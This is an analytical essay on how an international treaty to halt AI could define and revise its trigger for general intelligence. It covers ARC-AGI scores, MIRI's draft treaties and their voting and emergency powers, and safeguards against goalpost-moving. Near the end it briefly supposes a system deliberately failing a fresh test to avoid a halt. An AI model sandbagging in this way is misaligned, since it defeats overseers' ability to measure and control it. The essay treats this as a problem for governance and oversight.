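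That version lasted about five years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's grand prize required 85% and had its own rules on computation. If a treaty had copied only the 85% threshold, someone would have had to decide how much computation a system could use, nearly two years before Astra raised a similar question.

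ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but reasoning that was harder for machines, such as several rules that interact or apply in sequence. The designers also wanted to remove puzzles that a computer could solve by trying huge numbers of rules. They checked that at least two people had solved every puzzle within two attempts. By December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54% on it.

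In the third version, from March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the grids with games to test whether a system could explore, build a model of its surroundings, set its own goals and plan. A static puzzle tests little of this because the player already has all the information. After Astra's near-perfect score, ARC Prize began considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself.

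These are good reasons for changing a research tool. ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and a test that every leading model passes cannot measure that gap. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so its refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent with a position it had taken before the result.

The same policy would be dangerous in a treaty. If the experts replaced each test when a system was about to pass it, the halt would never begin, even if every revision had a sound scientific reason. ARC Prize also has a mild interest in keeping the question open, since an organisation that measures the distance to AGI has less to do once people agree that AGI has arrived.

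A treaty body could use ARC Prize's method if it kept the earlier results. Suppose Annex A required a system to pass tests of reasoning, exploration and learning. If a system passed the exploration test and the body later replaced that test, the pass could still count, unless the body found that the old test had leaked or otherwise failed to measure exploration. The new test would apply to later systems. Without such a rule, a developer could ask for a new examination each time its model passed.

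### Which Astra score would count?

A treaty body would face a choice between the two Astra scores even if it left the benchmark unchanged. The scores differ mostly because of what the model can remember between moves. OpenAI had explained the problem in July, before Astra's release, using its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and short notes, but it often had to work out the game again.

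When OpenAI turned on settings that preserve reasoning and condense conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that testers should use these settings because its own products use them.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on games it does not publish in full. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model uses before acting.

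| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored above 96% at every effort level. In the standard set-up, it scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, so more effort did not reliably raise the score. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

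OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9% result. ARC Prize decided to publish both results with clear labels. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but a treaty body has to decide whether the halt starts.

The strongest case for counting the higher score is that a halt trigger should be based on what a system can do. If a model fails because the testers erased its notes, the failure is weak evidence of what it could do for a customer or a government. The summary from Sanders and Casar takes this approach. It covers systems that exhibit the relevant abilities or "can easily be modified" to exhibit them, and switching on two settings is an easy modification.

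A body that always took the best score from any set-up could halt a system that passed only by luck. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of passing by luck in each set-up, independently of the others. With 20 set-ups, the chance of at least one lucky pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The body should therefore have to reproduce the best result in fresh runs before counting it.

It would also have to decide how much help a system may have. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third set-up that let the model write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its software. That is a fair objection to counting the results if the treaty's test compares the model with an unaided person, but a weaker one if the test is meant to measure what the system can do in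 the world, where it will usually have a computer.

OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, because the scale rewards people who finish and use few moves. Astra scored higher even in the standard set-up, at 62.7%, though on different games. A trigger based on the average person might therefore have applied to Astra in both set-ups, unlike the 90% mark in Annex A.

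The phrase "as efficiently as a human" in ARC Prize's definition of AGI is just as open to interpretation. ARC Prize measures efficiency in moves. If a treaty measured it in money instead, the human cost per game would be $12.78 based on the testers' pay before bonuses, but only 0.067 cents based on the price of electricity equal to the energy their brains used. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second.

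OpenAI wanted a higher score when it made its arguments in July. If a high score meant a halt, it would have good reason to defend the standard set-up it criticised, and it could borrow ARC Prize's argument that every developer should face the same conditions. Its rivals could then quote its July article in response. A treaty would do better to settle the principle for choosing test settings before anyone knows the scores, even if experts have to work out the settings for each new model.

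### Two claims that AGI had arrived

In September 2026, after Astra's release, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI president Greg Brockman called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Neither had named a test, so the AGI Society compared Astra with many of the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

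The proposals measure very different things. Nilsson's employment test checks whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for. Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, so a language model without a body could not attempt it. Some other tests depend on judging creative work. The AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

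The available scores support different answers about whether Astra is a general AI. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. If a treaty annex contained these six tests and ARC-AGI-3, whether Astra met the definition would depend on how the treaty combined the results.

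| Invented rule | Would Astra trigger a halt? |
|---|---|
| At least 90% on every test | No |
| At least 90% on any one test | Yes |
| An average of at least 65% | Yes if ARC-AGI-3 counts as 99.9%, no if it counts as 62.7% |

The averages are 69.4% and 64.1%. These rules also don't compare Astra with people. Most skilled adults would fail FrontierMath Tier 4 completely, so a score of 90% there is far above ordinary human ability, while the same score on a test of everyday computer use might be close to it. A treaty would need a separate human score for every test to measure human-level ability.

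The AGI Society raised another difficulty, using OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model generated the proof and that Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. One system's achievement doesn't show that another has the same ability, but a company that owns both can combine them, so a treaty that tests one model at a time might miss what the company can do.

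Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, answered Huang with criteria that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had published well before Astra existed. They listed ten varied tasks, from following the plot of a new film to writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Because they had fixed the list and the pass mark in advance, neither could easily change them to suit the result, although someone would still have to judge whether a book was good enough.

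Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers use, and Brockman's sells Astra, so both could benefit from excitement about AGI. Their statements did not require anyone to stop work. Under a generality trigger, the same statements could be used as evidence for halting their business, and executives would probably become much more careful about making them.

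## Draft treaties to halt AI and the revision powers they give

Several groups have drafted treaties to halt AI. Most of the drafts limit the computation that companies may use for training and let officials or governments change the limit, so that nobody has to decide whether a system is generally intelligent. Two of the most detailed drafts share much of their text. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the full version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's governance team published the other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. It puts the United States and China in charge.

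No government has negotiated either text, and the drafters say many of their numbers are guesses. The drafts are evidence of what their authors want, but not of how these powers would work under pressure.

### A definition in words and a limit in numbers

Both drafts define artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The definition comes with no test, and nobody could safely run the obvious one, so it is a concept, though the drafters call it operational. It also concerns danger more than breadth of ability, so a system that matched skilled adults at every cognitive task would fall outside it if it could not destroy humanity.

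Article IV of the book treaty sets the numerical limits that companies would follow from day to day. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any post-training run (further training of an existing model) above 10²³. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and accept monitoring. Below 10²² they need no permission. The MIRI agreement has the same three figures.

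Under *Article II*, development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended or what the system can do. If a company used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a weather model without permission, the treaty would treat the project as an attempt to build superintelligence. The clause includes no way to rebut this assumption. Both drafts let states respond to such attempts with sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A vote to lower the limit would therefore also widen the range of projects that other states could attack.

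The drafters would prefer to limit what systems can do, but they write that "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" a system's capabilities before training. Scher and colleagues add that a halt has to come before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well as its training. This is a serious objection to any trigger that tests finished systems for generality, because the developer already has the system by the time it passes. Testing partly trained models often enough would help.

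Both drafts provide for some testing of that kind. During a monitored run, the treaty's technical body can ask for partly trained copies of the model and pause the run if it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The drafts don't define "worrisome" or require a vote before a pause. The body can also test finished models to help decide whether the limits need to change, using methods it chooses and updates itself. Its experts would therefore have wide discretion over the tests, but the results could only pause a run or support a case for new limits.

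The limits apply to training, so they do little about systems that companies have already built. The drafters chose the 10²⁴ limit based on the models of mid-2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by then, and companies could keep using all of them under the agreement. If governments signed the same text today, OpenAI could keep running GPT-6 Astra whatever it scored on a test of generality. Scher and colleagues accepted the continued use of existing models partly to keep their economic benefits, and warned that the agreement would work less well as AI advanced.

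### Who can change the limits

| | Book treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Ordinary change to a limit | Council majority | Either council member can veto |
| Urgent change to a limit | Director-general alone, for 30 days | Director-general alone, for 30 days |
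| Keeping an urgent change | Council majority | Both council members |
| Exempting a safe project | Two thirds of the council | Technical body, subject to veto |
| Change to the main text | Every party | Both council members |

Under the book treaty, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus on a change and then votes. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to pass a change at a poorly attended meeting, and eight votes would always be enough. A new limit could therefore pass even if the United States and China both voted against it. The drafters concede that governments may hesitate to trust such a body, and suggest that negotiators could set different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each one matters and how quickly technology might make it outdated.

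Oddly, exempting one medical project from the limit takes two thirds of the council, but raising the limit for everybody takes only a majority. A government with eight of 15 votes for an exemption would fail to get it, but could then use the same eight votes to raise the limit. The drafters also say their strict amendment rule protects against short-term pressure to relax thresholds, but the council can relax them without an amendment.

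It is less clear whether a majority could redefine superintelligence. Article XIV lets the secretariat and the council change "specific definitions", such as those relevant to Articles IV to X, but requires an amendment for fundamental changes to the treaty's purpose. The definition of superintelligence mainly supports the ban in Article I, which is not among the examples. However, "such as" suggests that the list is incomplete, so a majority could argue that it was only updating a definition.

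A council could also weaken the limit by changing how inspectors count operations. Both drafts count them in two ways, as a raw total and as the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, and use whichever is higher. If each 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit operation, a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations would have an equivalent of 8 × 10²³, which is under the limit of 10²⁴. Dropping the raw total would therefore double the limit for such runs without changing the figure in the text.

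Under the MIRI agreement, amendments take effect when the council members agree, and other parties can only send in recommendations. This is meant to keep the number of governments that must agree as small as possible, so that the agreement can respond quickly. By contrast, under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A party that disliked a new limit could leave the MIRI agreement on 12 months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its larger clusters of AI chips. Even then, other states could act against it on credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

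The text is also ambiguous about whether a change takes effect when a government doesn't respond. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, while under Article XIV it may make them, subject to veto. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the body as updating the limits itself, consistent with Article XIV. On that reading, a change would stand if one government failed to respond, perhaps during a presidential transition. If the body can only propose changes, the change would fail without that government's response.

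### The thirty-day power

When waiting would pose a security risk, both drafts let the director-general act alone to immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. These changes would bind companies immediately, whereas WHO's director-general can only issue advice before governments agree.

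The drafters wanted this speed because a single discovery can leave a computation limit too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, a training run of about 1.4 × 10²³ operations could produce a model that previously required 10²⁴. The director-general could lower the limit to match on the same day, whereas the European Commission would need three to six months to change its threshold.

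However, the power covers "changes", so a director-general could also raise the limit for thirty days, perhaps to let a government train a model to defend against cyberattacks. The drafters estimate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. If the work divided evenly, 16,000 of them could perform 10²⁵ in the same time, and the finished model would still exist after the old limit returned. A mistaken reduction would usually delay developers by a month.

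Neither draft specifies whether the director-general may make the same change again on day 31. If so, one official could keep a limit in place indefinitely without the council's approval. Otherwise, the governments have to decide whether to keep the limit just as the delay starts to cost their companies money.

The director-general serves a four-year term and can serve a second, which is a reason to avoid offending the council. In the book treaty, two thirds of the council must agree to appoint or recall a director-general. In the MIRI agreement, both governments must agree on the appointment, so a dispute could leave the post empty, with nobody to use the emergency power.

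### Does consensus protect the limits?

Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement can resist short-term pressure to relax the limits because the council must reach consensus. This is true of formal changes. If an American company persuaded its government to seek a higher limit, China could refuse. But either government could also refuse to lower the limit. In the example of the new discovery, a single veto would return the limit to 10²⁴ after thirty days. The government with the most reason to veto would be the one whose companies could best exploit the new method.

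A limit on computation also becomes weaker when nobody changes it. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. If that continued, 10²⁴ operations two years after signing would achieve as much as 9 × 10²⁴ did at signing. After three years, they would achieve as much as 2.7 × 10²⁵ did at signing. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, both governments would have to agree every year to cut the limit by two thirds.

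To prevent this, the agreement bans research into better training methods. If the ban worked completely, the limits would need few changes and the veto would do little harm. But the drafters expect some progress to continue despite the ban, which is one reason they want regular tests. They also think the agreement would fail if researchers found a way to build powerful AI with far less computation.

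MIRI explains that a monitored training run needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, so it does not start if they disagree. But if the two governments disagree about lowering the limit on computation, training continues under the old limit. Requiring consensus protects against a dangerous change only when keeping the existing rule is safe, which becomes less likely each year for a limit on computation. It also gives no protection if both governments want to relax the limit, much as OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to drop their AGI clause.

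### Letting safety institutes judge the risk

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed giving experts more control. It reviewed earlier proposals, whose main thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One earlier draft had the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold, while two other researchers recommended reviews as often as every couple of months. The campaign group PauseAI added a test of ability to its threshold, covering models that developers expected to exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but acknowledged that such a rule might be hard to enforce because abilities are hard to predict.

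The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would use a computation threshold only to decide which models need close examination. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments set up to test advanced models, would choose the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. They would examine models above it at intervals during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that development paused. The institutes' experts would set the test and judge the risk without a vote by states.

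The proposal is unclear about what should happen when the experts are unsure. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it does. If the evidence is inconclusive, a developer would fail the first standard but would not have to pause under the second. This could happen often. Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluations are immature, and quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

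The institutes might also have trouble judging foreign companies. Some of the most revealing tests require access to a model's inner workings, which an institute may be able to get only for models developed in its own country. Other institutes would then have to accept its results. The American institute could therefore decide whether an American company had to stop, while answering to a government that might want the company to continue. That government had already reorganised its institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by mid-2025.

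### Who would certify a scientific consensus?

A halt also needs a rule for ending it. An October 2025 statement, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably. The statement does not name anyone to certify either condition.

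One way to measure consensus on safety would be to survey researchers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Few people would call the remaining 62% a broad consensus on safety, though they are a clear majority. Specialists in AI alignment, who study how to make systems pursue the aims people intend, might answer differently from employees of AI companies, so whoever chose the respondents would have a lot of influence over the result.

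The UN's scientific panel on AI could give an opinion instead, if it first published its method for reaching conclusions. A body that worked like the IPCC would let any government block the finding. A blocked finding would be less dangerous here than when a finding is needed to start a halt, because the ban would continue without agreement. But the ban might outlast the problem, or a government tired of waiting might declare by itself that a consensus existed.

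The scientists would also have to agree without the most important evidence, which would come only after the ban had ended. Scher and colleagues argue that alignment methods tested on weaker systems must work the first time on a system capable of taking over, since a failure could be permanent. Climate scientists, by contrast, can check a forecast against later temperatures.

The same paper lists "an established consensus" on alignment methods and a record of solved alignment problems over several years among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions. But the revision clause in its agreement mentions none of these conditions, so the United States and China could lift the restrictions by amendment regardless of what scientists thought.

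*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to set the pace of development. Such an assembly would be a more credible judge of public buy-in than a government eager to resume development. Its members would still depend on experts to tell them whether the technology was safe, and somebody would have to choose those experts.

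### Positions taken in 2026

Governments have been more willing to endorse human control of AI than to say who would judge whether a system had gone too far. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to license AI systems and halt the most dangerous capabilities, which would leave the judgment to national regulators. When Trump and President Xi of China discussed AI in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account also referred to human control. Neither description specifies who would decide that a system had gone too far.

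A US executive order of 29 September defined "Super Intelligence" as the technologies that the term "artificial intelligence" already covers, and Washington has urged other governments to adopt the new name. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, objects that if all AI is superintelligence, the word can no longer mark the point where stricter checks begin. If a treaty banned superintelligence without defining it, the American usage would extend the ban to all AI. No party would have meant that, so the parties would have to argue about what they had banned. The book treaty and the MIRI agreement avoid this problem by defining the word.

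OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the company wants the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as human abilities and confidence in safety grew. The companies that wanted to cross a limit would therefore help to set it. They would also need to agree on how to measure human ability. If the standard were people working with AI assistants, each better assistant would raise the limit for the next system.

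## Rules that keep revision from becoming goalpost-moving

A treaty, unlike OpenAI's proposal, could keep company staff off the body that revises its test, but the members would still have ties to their home governments and past employers. They would also know more about the tests than outsiders. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) points out that people who revise earlier decisions often have better information than observers, so observers struggle to tell a justified revision from an opportunistic one.

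### Signs of goalpost-moving

The date of a proposal is the easiest sign to check. If the body proposed a change before anyone knew the scores, it was not reacting to them. Vermeule's "veil of ignorance rules" similarly make officials decide before they can tell who will gain. He quotes a senator who in 1886 supported settling the rules for counting presidential votes early, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision". A developer may know its own scores weeks before the official testers do, so the proposal's date should be compared with the date the developer could first have run the test.

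A sound reason for changing the test also applies no matter whose system has passed it. Vermeule imagines a law that punishes theft only by "anyone named Vermeule". Even if lawmakers enacted it before any theft took place, it would still target one person. A treaty body could do much the same by refusing to count scores from models that preserve their hidden reasoning, if only one company's model did so. Members should be suspicious of any ruling that applies to only one case, and could ask themselves whether they would accept the same reason if a rival's system had passed.

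If the body discards two leaked tasks, it should discard them for every system tested on them and publish all the new scores. Recalculating only the leader's score would look like favouritism. Testing older systems can also show that a replacement test is too easy, as it would be if a three-year-old model that nobody considers general passed it.

The direction of past changes is weaker evidence. If each repair were equally likely to hasten or delay a halt, six in a row would go the same way only about 3% of the time. But leaked questions push scores up, so honest repairs to AI tests will usually delay a halt. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol's parties mostly tightened their limits, for good reasons. A one-sided record is still a reason to examine the individual changes more closely.

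### Fixing the concept and delegating the test

The parties can define general AI in the main text, where only an amendment can change the definition, and let experts revise the tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention separates its broad ban from its schedules in a similar way. Experts could then replace a leaked benchmark quickly, but they could not change the definition from "most cognitive tasks" to "most paid work".

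The Paris Agreement shows that a concept in a treaty can change without an amendment. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that 1.5°C had become the agreement's primary temperature goal, relying on two decisions the parties had made at climate conferences. Rajamani objects in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* that both decisions also reaffirmed the promise to stay well below 2°C. She had been counsel for Vanuatu, which wanted a strong opinion, so her criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan.

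Parties to a halt treaty would also adopt compromise texts at their meetings. They could agree in advance that such a text changes the treaty's concept of general AI only if they expressly state the change in it. This rule would make it harder to corrupt a good concept, but it would also make a badly chosen one just as hard to correct.

### Deciding before the results

A treaty can require the body to judge each system by the test in force when it evaluated that system. Nobody could then raise the pass mark for a system after seeing its score. Vermeule argues that the American ban on retroactive criminal laws has a similar effect, because legislators who could punish past conduct would know whom they were punishing.

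The drawback is that a defective test binds everyone too. A company might also rush to get its system cleared before a stricter test takes effect. To prevent this, clearances could expire when the test changes. American law allows many retroactive civil laws but bars retroactive criminal punishment, and a treaty could draw a similar line. Under a new test, a company could be required to stop training an older system without being punished for past training.

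The body can also prepare replacement tasks before it needs them, and publish its rules for deciding that a task has leaked and for choosing the substitute. Medical research offers some evidence that such commitments matter. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things had also changed, including the quality of existing treatments, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

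Publishing the replacement questions before the test would let developers train on them. The body could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them, and release the questions after use.

A delay before changes take effect gives further protection, as Kydland and Prescott argued. Members of the US Congress, for example, cannot receive a pay rise they have voted for until after the next House election. In a halt treaty, however, a six-month delay would also keep a leaked test in use for that long.

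### One-way rules

A one-way rule makes it easier to bring a halt forward than to delay it. For example, a treaty might let a simple majority of states lower the pass mark but require three quarters to raise it. The argument is that a missed halt may be irreversible. If the parties lower the mark by mistake, they can restore it later, but a system trained while the mark was too high will still exist after they lower it.

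The Paris Agreement has the best-known clause of this kind, under which each country's new climate pledge "will represent a progression" beyond its last one. The International Court of Justice read this as a duty to make pledges more demanding over time. Rajamani thinks "will" expresses a strong expectation rather than a duty, because most of the article's other provisions use "shall".

No treaty body can enforce progression. The agreement's compliance committee has taken up 171 cases over the duty to submit a pledge, but it may not examine a pledge's contents. Expert reviewers may not judge whether a pledge is adequate either.

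According to the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, the latest round of these pledges, known as NDCs, implies that energy emissions will rise by 0.4% a year until 2035, or fall by 0.3% a year if countries also meet their conditional promises. The previous round implied cuts of about 1% a year until 2030. These totals reflect the American withdrawal, so they do not prove that individual countries weakened their pledges. But they suggest that a one-way clause achieves little if nobody can reject a weak pledge.

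It can be hard to tell whether a change to a generality trigger loosens or tightens it. Adding a task delays the halt if a system must pass every task on the list, but brings it closer if passing any one task is enough. The effect of swapping one task for another is unclear until systems have tried both. The body could run several existing systems on the old and new versions, and treat a change as loosening if it lowered the score of any leading system.

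One-way rules also let honest mistakes accumulate. Suppose the right pass mark is 90%, and each year the experts mistakenly propose moving it by two points, up or down with equal probability. If only reductions take effect, the mark falls by an average of one point a year and reaches about 80% after ten years. If increases require a larger majority instead of being banned, the experts can reverse some of these mistakes, though more slowly.

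### A halt that starts by default

Under a default halt, training stops a fixed period after a passing score unless the body decides that the result was wrong. If the body cannot agree, the halt therefore goes ahead, whereas without the default training would continue.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this method for United Nations sanctions. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had broken it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, because a veto would only block the resolution Iran needed. France, Germany and Britain complained in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions suspended won four of the nine votes it needed, according to the Associated Press' *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions* (2025), and the sanctions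 returned at the end of the month.

The European Union's rules on budget deficits had the opposite result. Since December 2011, any fine the European Commission recommends for a eurozone country has taken effect unless a large majority of governments rejects it. Gros (2016), in *The second death of the Stability Pact*, put that majority at two thirds of finance ministers. Yet by 2021 no country had paid such a fine.

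*Avoiding the Inappropriate* (Sacher, 2021) traces how this happened, using official documents, news reports and 22 interviews with officials. In 2013 the Commission found that Belgium had not taken effective action on its deficit, but it recommended no fine. In 2015 it made no such finding against France. In 2016 it made one against both Spain and Portugal, then proposed cancelling their fines. Sacher concludes that Commission officials thought punishment inappropriate and used the flexibility in the rules to avoid it.

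The default in the deficit rules began only after the Commission recommended a fine, so the Commission could avoid triggering it by not recommending one. In a halt treaty, a recorded score or a developer's failure to submit a system on time should trigger the default, so that a reluctant official can't block it by withholding a recommendation.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which monitored training runs could use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist. New methods would be banned by default, so even a harmless improvement would have to wait for approval.

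### Reasons, interests and secret questions

The body should publish its reasons for each change, the evidence, and any member's dissent. Outsiders often couldn't tell from the work of WHO's emergency committees which criteria an outbreak had met. Governments can also learn from a dissent that a supposedly technical repair is controversial. But publicity can discourage frank argument. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that US Federal Reserve officials voiced disagreement less often in meetings after 1993, when they learned that the transcripts would become public. A treaty body could publish votes and reasons while keeping its discussions confidential.

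Conflict-of-interest rules can bar members from benefiting from their decisions. In 1791 the French assembly writing a constitution made its own members ineligible for the first legislature under it. A halt treaty could similarly bar its experts from working for an AI company for several years after they leave. Rules can also replace a member for a single decision. When the US Senate tries a president, the chief justice presides instead of the vice president, who would become president if the Senate convicted. An expert could likewise step aside when a former employer's system came up.

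These rules exclude some of the people who understand the newest systems best. The body could hear evidence from them without giving them a vote. Vermeule also warns that officials may do less when they have nothing to gain. A treaty body whose members had no stake in the tests might fail to update them.

Secret questions help detect leaks. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI safety commitments, a model can appear capable because it has memorised similar tasks, so designers try to keep questions and answers off the public web. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 public questions correctly, but only 60 of 100 secret ones of equal difficulty. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5.7 percentage points. The 30-point gap is more than five times that, so a leak is a likely explanation. With ten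 questions of each kind, the same gap would be only about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance.

The body could make the secret questions harder without anyone noticing, so outside auditors should compare the two sets and check them against the published fingerprint. They should also check who else has seen the questions. After OpenAI announced a record score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in December 2024, it emerged that the company had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems.

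Scheduled reviews make the timing of a change less suspicious and give the body a reason to repair tests that nobody has complained about. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years, and they completed the first review in 2023. Of the countries behind 64 later pledges, 88% said the review had informed their pledge, though this is self-reported. AI tests would need a review at least once a year, with a separate procedure for leaks. But every company and government would know when to lobby, and some leading system would probably be close to the pass mark at each review.

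### A hypothetical case

Suppose a treaty with 12 parties requires a halt once a system passes eight of ten listed tasks. In year one the leading system passes tasks 1 to 6. In year two it also passes tasks 7 and 8, but testers learn that both had leaked into its training data. In year three the expert body proposes replacing tasks 6, 7 and 8. Task 6 has not leaked, but the body now considers it too easy.

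The leak does not settle whether the system is general, because the system might have passed the two tasks anyway. Assuming the system does not change between years two and three, it will pass all three new tasks and score eight again if it is general, but fail them and score five if it is not.

Under fixed wording, the eight passes start a halt in year two despite the leak. If the system is not general, the halt is a mistake and lasts until the parties amend the treaty.

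A single official who controlled the test could postpone the finding until the new tasks were ready. The halt would then begin in year three if the system was general, after its developer had been free to work for an extra year, and would not begin if the system was not general. This assumes that the official replaces the tasks only once. Under pressure from the leader's government, the official might find the next set too easy as well.

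The parties can change the tasks by a two-thirds vote, but a score of eight still starts the halt automatically, so the halt begins in year two. If eight states approve the new tasks in year three, the halt continues if the system is general and ends if it is not. Five states could block the new tasks, and states that are behind might want to, because the change could release the leading state from the halt.

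Under the one-way rule, the old test stays in force until its replacement is ready, so the halt again begins in year two. Replacing tasks that the leader has passed counts as loosening and requires nine votes, three quarters of the parties. Four states could therefore prolong a needless halt by blocking the replacement. But the rule also stops states from deleting the leaked tasks before replacements exist. Under the two-thirds procedure, eight states could have done so in year two and prevented the halt.

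| Procedure | When the halt starts | If the system is general | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | Year two | Correct | Needless halt until an amendment |
| Single official who waits | Year three, if at all | At least a year late | Correct, no halt |
| Two-thirds vote | Year two | Correct | Needless halt for a year, or longer if five states block the repair |
| One-way rule | Year two | Correct | Needless halt for a year, or longer if four states block the repair |

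Replacing task 6 is the suspicious part of the proposal. The system passed that task in year one, so the body had a year to call it too easy before the result mattered. Replacing it is also unnecessary, because with new versions of tasks 7 and 8 alone, a system that was not general would score six and not trigger the halt. If the new task 6 turned out harder than intended, a general system might fail it, score seven and not trigger the halt either. The parties should therefore vote on each replacement separately.

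A reserve of secret tasks would improve the one-way rule. The passing score in year two would start a two-month pause while testers tried fresh versions of the leaked tasks. A general system would then face a full halt that year, and the developer of any other system would lose two months.

If a system passes a test whose questions have leaked, the pass should count until the system fails a fresh version. Otherwise, a company could escape a halt by deliberately training on the questions. The testers would still have to check that the system was not failing the fresh version on purpose.

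### False alarms, obstruction and shared bias

One-way rules can cause false alarms, and a state that has to stop for no good reason may leave the agreement, after which the rules no longer bind it. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, though that agreement's progression clause was hardly the main cause.

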